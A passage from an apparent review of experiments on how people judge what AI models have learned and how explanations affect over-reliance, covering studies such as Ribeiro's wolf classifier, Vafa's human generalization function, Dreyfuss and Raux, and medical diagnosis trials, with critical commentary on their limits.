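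Because the researchers applied the treatment themselves, this is evidence of cause and effect, which neither the grooming ratings nor the Alzheimer's classifier can provide. But it is evidence about the treatment rather than the model, because a combination can work for reasons other than those that led researchers to choose it. A result in mice also may not carry over to patients.

Some predictions fail such tests. *Hakken* (2026) presents a system that predicts future biomedical discoveries. Its developers worked with biomedical researchers and sent three predicted relationships between genes to an independent laboratory. The predictions came from the system's output rather than from a study of its internals. The laboratory confirmed that TP53, the gene most often mutated in human cancers, affects the activity of a gene called BAMBI, and that RAF1 reduces the activity of TNF, which is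 involved in inflammation. The third prediction was that SOAT1, a gene involved in processing fats, affects STAT3, which is linked to inflammation and cancer, but the laboratory found no effect on STAT3 when it stimulated SOAT1 in liver cells. The developers had a plausible account of why each of the three relationships would matter for disease, so they could not have used plausibility to identify the one that would fail.

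## Experiments on how people judge what a model has learned

Researchers who search a network for new facts can examine its internals and test it on thousands of cases, but most users see only a few of its outputs, sometimes with an explanation of each. From these they build a mental model, a set of beliefs about how the system works and where it fails. In experiments, these beliefs are often wrong in predictable ways.

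### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to see whether people would notice its flaw. They trained it on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it labeled the animal a wolf whenever the bottom of the picture showed snow or a light background, whatever the animal looked like.

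The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's predictions. It misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow, and got the other eight right. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which showed the parts of each picture that mattered most to the prediction, and answered the questions again.

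| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

More than half of the students missed the snow at first, despite having relevant training and seeing two revealing errors. Those who mentioned it also suggested other patterns. The explanations clearly helped the students find the shortcut, but the study can't show that explanations help people trust the right models, because every student saw a bad classifier. An explanation might have lowered their trust in a good one too.

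Another experiment by Ribeiro's team did include a better model. They compared their classifier of posts about atheism and Christianity with a second version trained without many of the misleading words. The original was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on new web pages about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Online workers who saw explanations of both usually chose the second version. Most users have to judge a single model, which is probably harder than comparing two.

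### From one answer to the next

A language model can attempt almost any question, so nobody can check it on everything they might use it for. Instead, people ask it a few questions and guess how it would do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function. It gives a person's belief that a model will answer question *x* correctly, after they have seen its answer to another question *x*′.

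Researchers asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of test questions, on subjects such as law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Because most random pairs of questions did not change participants' estimates, the researchers gathered the data in stages. After each stage, they trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates. The final dataset had 18,972 judgments.

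BERT predicted fairly well which pairs would change people's beliefs. Its AUC was 0.81 on 492 new pairs, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. GPT-4, which was given ten examples instead of being trained, reached 0.64. BERT's predictions also show how people generalise. A wrong answer about chemistry is likely to change beliefs about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television comedy has no effect on beliefs about arithmetic. In general, wrong answers matter more, with an average predicted 46% chance of changing a belief, compared with 32% for right answers.

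People decide what to ask a model based on what they think it can do, so a better model can give them worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic, but assumes that the second can do all mathematics. If there are ten questions of each kind, the user asks the first model only the ten arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The second model is at least as good on every question, but the user asks it all 30 and gets ten wrong answers.

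To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored people's beliefs against the answers of eight language models. If *b* is the belief that an answer will be right, the score is

(sum of *b* over right answers + *α* × sum of (1 − *b*) over wrong answers) / (number right + *α* × number wrong).

The number *α* is how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss a right one. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their belief is at least *α* / (1 + *α*), which is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. These are the scores for three of the models:

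| Confidence the user requires | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion weights) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when both kinds of mistake counted equally, and worst when trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as the other mistake. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence and therefore do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

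The scores in the last column suggest that people find GPT-4's errors slightly harder to anticipate, not that they would get more errors by using it. Nearly all the weight in that column is on wrong answers, so the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong and does not reflect how many it gets wrong. Suppose a strong model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and a weak model gets 60 wrong, and people give these questions an average chance of 63% and 61%, respectively, of being answered correctly. The strong model would score lower, but a user who relied on each model in proportion to these beliefs would accept about 13 wrong answers from the strong model and 37 from the weak one. The differences in the last column are also small, and the beliefs used in the calculation are estimates from BERT rather than the choices of real users.

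Llama-2 correctly identified a footballer's position after a series of swaps. This made participants more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but failed to identify which of two people had done something clearly wrong.

A smaller experiment compared judgments about models with judgments about people. Participants saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or a language model had given them. When participants were confident that the next answer would be right, or expected it to be wrong, they were correct more often if the answer came from a person. Only 15 people supplied the human answers, and the questions came from two tasks. Still, the result suggests that the way people generalise from one answer to another works better for other people than for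 language models.

### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, explain why. They propose that people judge an AI system as they would judge a student, by assuming that it has a general level of ability and that it finds the same problems difficult as people do. An easy mistake is then much stronger evidence of low ability than a hard one. Suppose that strong students solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak students solve 70% and 20%. If a student is equally likely to be strong or weak, one result changes the odds like this:

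| Result | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 14% |
| Fails a hard problem | 33% |
| Solves an easy problem | 58% |
| Solves a hard problem | 75% |

Judging ability by how hard the problems are for people works well for students, but it misleads people about a system that fails on different problems. Dreyfuss and Raux gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for adults recruited online. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so problems that most people could solve were no easier for it.

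The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 others to predict the results of a randomly chosen person. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants' estimates of the chance of success fell by about 6.5 points for a person and about 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They therefore expected human difficulty to affect ChatGPT's results less than a person's, but it hardly affected ChatGPT's results at all. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one.

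A second experiment tested whether practice corrected these beliefs. It used two sets of problems, one easy for people and one hard. People answered 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set correctly, while the AI answered 66% of each correctly. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or to the AI, and learned after each choice whether the answer was right. They then made a final choice for ten new problems of each kind. Using people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones was the best choice and would give 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 for using the AI throughout.

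For 59 participants, the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers. For another 58, the researchers described it as a black box. In the group with the human-like AI, 34% chose AI for both sets and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group. Both groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The same habit can also make people trust a system too little. Dreyfuss and Raux took real conversations from Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions, and chose pairs of answers that parents had rated as equally useless, but where one answer was a more reasonable misunderstanding of the question. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food. Among 905 current or expecting parents, those who saw the less reasonable mistakes lost more trust in Dewey. Afterward,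 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Parents had rated most of Dewey's answers as highly useful, but the participants didn't know this, so they had some reason to take a bizarre mistake as a bad sign.

ChatGPT's 2023 results are little guide to which tasks are difficult for current models, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not present them as a general rule. Sometimes the tasks that are harder for humans are also harder for models. *SciPredict* (2026) tested language models on predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments and found that they were more accurate on tasks that human experts had rated as easier. The experts' ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. People who expect AI to struggle with the same tasks they do may therefore be right about one kind of task and wrong about another,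 with no obvious sign of which kind they are facing.

### What people infer from a model's wording

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities contain information about whether it is right. Users normally see only the model's text, which can sound sure or unsure. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches users.

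Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers used AUC to compare how well the participants' estimates and the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones.

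| | Model's internal probability | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The participants were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones. They also overestimated how often the models were right, although the choice of questions probably exaggerated this. The researchers had picked questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 got only 55% and 50% of their questions right. Someone who knew roughly how accurate these models usually were could have seemed overconfident on such difficult questions. This doesn't explain the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence.

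In the GPT-3.5 experiments, people's confidence differed from the model's accuracy by an average of about 29 percentage points, whether or not they rated their own knowledge of the topic highly. The participants were members of the public rating themselves, so the result may not apply to experts.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. They began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and were either long, short, or limited to the answer and the statement of confidence (typically 115, 34 and 9 words for GPT-3.5). Participants were sensibly more confident in answers that sounded surer. But they were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, which did not help them recognise right answers. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference too small to matter.

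Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Here, participants estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Developers could therefore have a model write "I am not sure" when its internal confidence is low. However, the test reused existing responses, so it does not show how people would react to a system that always worked this way.

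Better estimates did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. To improve on an answer they doubt, people still need to know a better one or have another source to check.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound surer than they should. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. After giving an answer, a model may also write whatever best supports it. The experiments did not test either idea.

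### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also misjudge their own understanding. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zip and a can opener. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation, rating their understanding again along the way.

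People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One reason may be that they confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how short-range radio carries sound. People may also assume they know how a device's parts interact because they can name the main ones.

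Explanations of predictive models could encourage the same mistake by listing the parts. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested this with a model that combined 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each borrower to predict whether they would miss a loan payment. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, coloured to show how much, according to SHAP, each fact had raised or lowered the predicted risk. They could also bring up more requests, or invent a borrower and see the prediction.

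Forty people took part over video with a researcher present, and 107 took part online by themselves. They rated their understanding on a scale from 1 (knowing what facts the model used) to 7 (also knowing how much each value mattered and how the facts interacted).

| Average rating of own understanding | With a researcher | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | (not asked) | 4.33 |
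| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, participants predicted the model's output for a borrower to within a range of 20 percentage points. In the other two, they picked the borrower with the highest or lowest risk from a group of three. They averaged 2.85 correct answers with a researcher present and 2.66 online. Guessing would have averaged 1.86, so participants had learned something about the model, though less than they thought.

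Writing an explanation lowered people's ratings of their own understanding only when a researcher was present. These participants spent about 11 minutes on the task, while those online spent less than seven. The online group stayed confident until they saw their results, and then rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations. So asking users to explain a model to themselves may correct overconfidence only if they make a real effort.

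The study shows that people overestimated their understanding, but it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. The online group's average was already 4.33 without explanations, and no comparison group took the same test without seeing them. Such a group would show whether the explanations increased people's actual understanding as much as their confidence.

Chromik and colleagues also asked six participants to think aloud, and they often turned a few cases into a general rule. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were a high risk, but missed that another fact, such as gender, also affected the prediction. Some assumed that a fact always pushes the risk in one direction, for example that more dependants could only raise it. When they found exceptions, they called the model illogical.

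### Projection or too few examples

These mistakes have two plausible explanations. People may project human reasoning onto the system, or they may generalise sensibly from too few examples.

Several findings support the idea that people project human traits onto models. Projection explains why people expected ChatGPT to struggle with problems that people find hard, and why they predicted human answers more accurately than ChatGPT's. People also project human preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf, and their average predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Researchers can make the same mistake. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that someone who sees a model define "metaphor" correctly will expect it to recognise metaphors, because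 a person who can define the term can usually recognise examples, but models often can't.

The other explanation is that people had little evidence. Vafa's participants saw one answer before revising their estimate, and Ribeiro's students saw ten photographs. Chromik's online participants could look at as many loan requests as they liked, but spent an average of only 3.8 minutes doing so. People can generalise well from a few examples when their assumptions suit the task. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), people inferred rules about numbers from examples, and a statistical model that weighs many possible rules at once predicted their guesses well. Most pairs of questions in Vafa's survey left people's beliefs unchanged, which is also a sign of caution.

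Seeing more examples of what a model can do does not always correct people's expectations of it. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI system that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after they had seen evidence against this. In the experiment with 60 choices, a third of the participants with the human-like AI still used it for problems that people solved more often. The group with the black box did better with the same opportunity to learn, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the difference between the groups.

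The two explanations are compatible, however. Someone who knows little about a system has to start from some assumption, and what they know about people is the easiest one to reach for. Dreyfuss and Raux describe projection in this way:

perceived difficulty for AI = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × actual difficulty for AI,

where *λ* runs from 0 to 1 and is larger when a person has less reliable information about the AI. On this view, projection is a reasonable starting point that people abandon too slowly, especially when the system's name and manner keep reminding them of a person.

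Some failures would be hard to predict even without projection. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes systems that are accurate on average but fail in scattered places, so a right answer to one question is little guide to whether they will answer a similar one correctly. ChatGPT's results on Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics problems partly fit this description. A user who made no assumptions based on human difficulty could have learned that ChatGPT solved about four in five of the problems, but knowing how hard each problem was for humans would not have helped them predict which ones it would get wrong.

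## Experiments on what explanations do to users

Developers often add explanations to a predictive system hoping to correct mistaken beliefs like these. Some experiments test whether explanations help users predict the model's output for a new case. Others test whether users catch more of its errors, and many ask users how satisfied they are or how much they trust the system. Researchers don't always distinguish these outcomes, although an explanation can improve one without improving the others. A doctor who had read the asthma rule could predict that the pneumonia model would give an asthma patient a low risk score but still follow it and send the patient home. Another doctor might find an explanation satisfying without being able to predict the score or see what was wrong with it.

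### True details about a discriminatory model

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the US bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. The model was 93.7% accurate on a dataset of 20,000 candidates from 1991 to 1997. Since 94.8% of the candidates passed, predicting that everyone would pass would have been more accurate. The two sets of predictions differ only for Black men, so the model's lower accuracy means that most of the Black men in the dataset passed.

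The 83 participants, recruited online, each judged whether eight candidates would pass. A baseline group of 28 saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and some basic facts about the model, such as that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed it. Another 27 also saw accuracy statistics. The remaining 28 saw all of this, plus charts of how the candidate compared with others on every feature in the data and short profiles of three similar candidates.

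The added details were accurate but did not help anyone judge the model. The charts covered features such as grades, although the model used only race and gender. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted all Black men would fail.

| | Group with all the details | Other two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the model's predictions | 82.6% | 69.5% |
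| Followed its wrong predictions | 89.3% | 75.3% |
| Average satisfaction score for the explanation | 34.2 | 26.4 |

Showing people the full set of details raised their agreement with the model by about 13 percentage points overall and by 14 points when the model was wrong, so it must have raised agreement with right and wrong predictions by similar amounts. People who saw all the details also trusted the model more than the baseline group did.

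In their written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the baseline group raised problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. The baseline group also rated the model less fair on race, at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 in each of the other groups. Ratings of gender bias and of the model's overall ethics did not differ significantly. Only three participants, one in each group, partly worked out what the model relied on, and nobody fully identified its rule.

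The groups were small, and the researchers deliberately left out anything that would have exposed the model's discrimination, such as a list of how much each feature mattered, which would have had only two entries if it were honest. The experiment therefore shows how easily someone could hide discrimination, but not that explanations in general hide it. Correll's team only had to choose which true facts to display, whereas Slack and colleagues had to build a special classifier to make LIME and SHAP misleading.

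### Persuasive whether right or wrong

Explanations that nobody designed to mislead can also make people follow a model's errors. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 cases each. For each case, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. They earned more when they gave more points to the correct diagnosis. About half the students also saw clinical reasons for each recommendation, such as symptoms and test results. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time.

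| Average probability given to the correct diagnosis | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o was right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4o was wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

These figures amount to a gain of 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and a loss of 4.9 when it was wrong. The paper's abstract instead gives a gain of 4.3 and a loss of 4.6. The larger gain fits better with the paper's reported overall improvement of about 3.2 points, since 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 is about 3.3, while the abstract's figures would give 1.9.

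Either way, the explanations helped on average because the advice was usually right. If the effects in the table stayed the same, explanations would do more harm than good only when the advice was right less than 44% of the time (4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9) = 0.44). This calculation treats all diagnostic errors as equally serious.

Most of the students' loss of confidence in the right diagnosis came from the wrong advice itself, rather than the reasons given for it. In the cases where GPT-4o was wrong, students who began with the right diagnosis gave it an average probability of 79.9%. This fell to 35.7% after they saw the wrong recommendation alone, and to 21.3% for those who also saw reasons.

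Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate students seemed to think the advice was. If a student gives a diagnosis probability *p* and advice with accuracy *μ* then recommends it, the student should raise the probability to

*pμ* / (*pμ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *μ*)/4).

The formula includes a 4 because wrong advice could name any of four other diagnoses. If the advice is 73.4% accurate, a student who starts at 40% should move to about 88%. When the advice was right and came with reasons, students moved as far as if it were 88.2% accurate, which would take this student to 95%. Some of this extra movement may have been sensible, because the formula treats the recommendation as the only new evidence, while a good reason can also remind a student of a symptom they had overlooked. But reasons also made students treat wrong advice as more accurate, raising the implied accuracy from 75.8% to 79.2%.

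Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found the same pattern among 623 members of the public, who looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an image classifier's prediction, which was right for ten and wrong for two. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see one of four displays:

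| Shown with the prediction | Change in accuracy when it was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the classifier's confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. By a similar calculation, they would lead to fewer right answers than the prediction alone if the classifier were right less than about 58% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the displays.

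A separate language model, GPT-4V, received each of the classifier's predictions and wrote a justification for it, so these explanations did not record how the classifier had reached its predictions. In one case, the classifier misclassified an irregular but benign mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. A person without medical training could see that this was true and take it as confirmation of the diagnosis.

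Participants trusted the written explanations more than heatmaps or similar photographs when the prediction was right, especially when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. According to the preprint, GPT-4V wrote each explanation in a single attempt, and dermatologists judged the quality. A trade-press report, DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), instead describes the explanations as intentionally low quality. The researchers do acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

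They also gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the skin condition themselves. Wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, but they could not have lowered it much, because the doctors' first answer, given without help, was right only 11.5% of the time. Xu and colleagues interpret the result as resistance to the AI's errors. Among 320 medical students who did the same task, a larger share than among the doctors were right only when the AI was right, which is better evidence that expertise helps.

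Explanations sometimes lead people to follow good advice more often without much changing how often they follow bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed 74.6% of correct advice with explanations, compared with 69.9% without them. They overrode 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers' combined measure, "appropriate reliance", improved, but they warn that this does not mean explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice. When a system is usually right, a combined score can improve just because people follow the system more often.

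### Reasons for rejecting a proposal

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on entries to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, a competition run by MIT Solve for projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with its reasons.

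Wright (September 2026) reported on a newer version of the paper in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. Recommendations improved people's decisions, but not when they came with reasons, because people then became more likely to reject proposals that should have passed. People given reasons also made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice.

Press accounts make this result sound more definite than it is. Wright describes all 228 screeners as experienced, but the Harvard Business School AI Institute counts 72 experts and 156 non-experts. A rejection counted as "wrong" if it disagreed with a panel of experts (four, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*), and nobody knew which projects would succeed. The experiment therefore shows that reasons made screeners reject more proposals that the panel liked, not that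 they made screeners miss successful innovations. In the 2025 abstract, Lane and colleagues say only that explanations "may" increase the rejection of promising unconventional ideas.

An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), also reports that screeners overrode GPT-4 more often when they engaged more with its objective reasons for failing a proposal. People who were already sceptical may have read those reasons more carefully, or careful reading may have helped people find mistakes.

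### Explanations that show the flaw

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) gave some clinicians direct evidence of what a model used, which Correll's participants lacked. According to The Hospitalist, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states reviewed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half of those who saw AI predictions also saw which parts of an image the model had relied on.

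The clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with a normal model and its explanations than without AI. With models that the researchers had deliberately biased, they were 11.3 points less accurate than without AI. Explanations did not reduce the harm, even though the highlighted regions showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives low bone density in patients over 80 as an example of such information.

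In Ribeiro's experiment, by contrast, most students who saw the snow highlighted realised that the classifier was relying on the snow rather than the wolf. Snow is obviously not part of an animal, but a highlighted patch of bone on a medical image is harder to interpret, because the clinician has to decide whether it could be relevant as well as make the diagnosis.

### When checking is easier than doing the task

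Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking a prediction against the benefit of getting the answer right. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. In many earlier experiments, explanations had not made checking that much easier. For example, reading an AI's argument about a passage can take about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question without help.

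In a simplified version of this account, checking is worthwhile when

chance that the AI is wrong × value of a right answer > cost of checking.

Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five and checking always reveals the right answer. Checking is then worth up to 10 cents of effort if a right answer earns 50 cents, but only a fifth of a cent if it earns one cent.

The researchers tested the account with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

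In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, where finding the way out took much more effort, people shown the path followed fewer wrong suggestions. They also got more answers right, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

A second experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". Participants had to trace these through the maze one step at a time, and they followed about as many wrong suggestions as people with no explanation. In a third experiment, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. In a fourth experiment, 114 participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when each right answer paid 50 cents rather than one cent.

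These results show that over-reliance is avoidable and depends on effort and reward. But the highlighted path was an unusually good explanation. An unbroken path from the start to an exit proves that the exit is right, so a person can check the answer without solving the maze. A person cannot check a cancer diagnosis this way from a heatmap of a mole. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves and made every error visible as a broken wall, whereas ordinary attribution methods cannot guarantee that errors will be visible.

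The account explains why explanations failed to help Jabbour's clinicians, who still had to do most of the diagnostic work. It explains less well why explanations made things worse for Khanna's students and Xu's participants. On this account, an explanation that doesn't make checking easier should leave over-reliance unchanged, as the written directions did. Vasconcelos's team had tried to remove anything that might affect trust, for instance by calling the AI's answers "suggestions" and not saying how accurate it was. Explanations that sound like expert reasoning probably have a separate persuasive effect.

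In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help. Those who felt they could see how the AI worked were less likely to abandon a right answer for its wrong one. But they also tended to think the AI more competent and to hold it more responsible for the decision, and people with these attitudes abandoned right answers more often. The researchers randomly assigned only whether people saw explanations, so the results don't establish that the attitudes caused the mistakes.

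The effect of an explanation may also depend on how much effort people are willing to make. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, combined data from 242 people who judged loan or job applications, and compared explanations of a single prediction with summaries of the model's general rules. When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, explanations of the single prediction reduced over-reliance among people who said they disliked demanding thought, but increased it among people who enjoyed it. This result is based on only 133 decisions, and the interaction was barely significant. In Vasconcelos's hardest mazes, the same trait did not clearly change the effect of an explanation.

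### Evidence in place of explanations

If the effort of checking matters, giving people the evidence behind a prediction might help more than explaining the prediction. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong answers from an AI, while clickable sources encouraged people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. But Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report in *Show me the evidence* that participants in the same experiment clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time.

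Warren and colleagues made checking easier by putting the evidence on the same screen as the prediction. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as people use to build it. An AI labelled each claim true or false, and was wrong about half of them. Participants chose whether to use its verdict or do more research, and could click to open two short documents about the claim. A control group saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. A second group also saw reasons for the verdict, and a third also saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty.

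| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Rated helpfulness (1–5) | 3.88 | 3.80 | 3.32 |

64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. This supports the idea that people check more when checking is easy. The five-minute limit on each claim and the instruction to evaluate the AI may also have encouraged checking.

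People with written reasons opened less of the evidence and found the explanations more helpful, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they used wrong verdicts. They may have used the reasons as a summary of the documents. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people have access to evidence. However, every group had the evidence, so the experiment does not show how much having it reduced over-reliance. People may also have chosen to do more research because they were unsure, not because they had spotted a mistake.

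### Better estimates without better predictions of the model

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested counterfactual explanations on 236 people who estimated house prices with an AI's help. A typical counterfactual gives one altered case, such as the same house with 120 square metres of floor space instead of 100. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 115 to 140 square metres. The researchers compared both kinds with feature importance scores and with no explanation.

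Participants first saw the AI's predictions, along with any explanation their group was given, and estimated the houses' true prices. Those shown intervals made more accurate estimates than those shown no explanation. Participants then saw new houses without the AI's predictions and estimated both the price and what the AI would predict. The groups did not differ significantly on either task. Finally, participants chose whether to rely on the AI or on themselves. Those who had seen intervals chose the AI more often, but only when they had full information about the house.

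Röber and colleagues describe the better price estimates as better understanding of the model. That seems too generous, because participants could improve their estimates just by staying closer to the AI's prediction, and those shown intervals were no better at predicting the AI's output. The researchers also call intervals superior to the other explanations, although the differences between explanations were not significant.

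The experiment is also not a strong test of the idea that explanations help people catch errors by making the AI's answers easier to check. An interval shows how the model would respond to a different house, which doesn't make the price of this one much easier to check. If that idea is right, intervals should do little to help people catch errors, but the researchers did not measure this separately. Participants generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the AI more often was a good strategy in this experiment.

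Across several experiments, the three outcomes often diverge:

| Experiment | Predicting the model's output | Catching its errors | Satisfaction or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh's readable apartment model | Better | Worse in two experiments | Slightly more confidence in the model |
| Correll's bar-exam model | Not tested, but nobody fully identified its rule | Worse | Higher |
| Warren's written reasons | Not tested | No clear difference | Rated more helpful |
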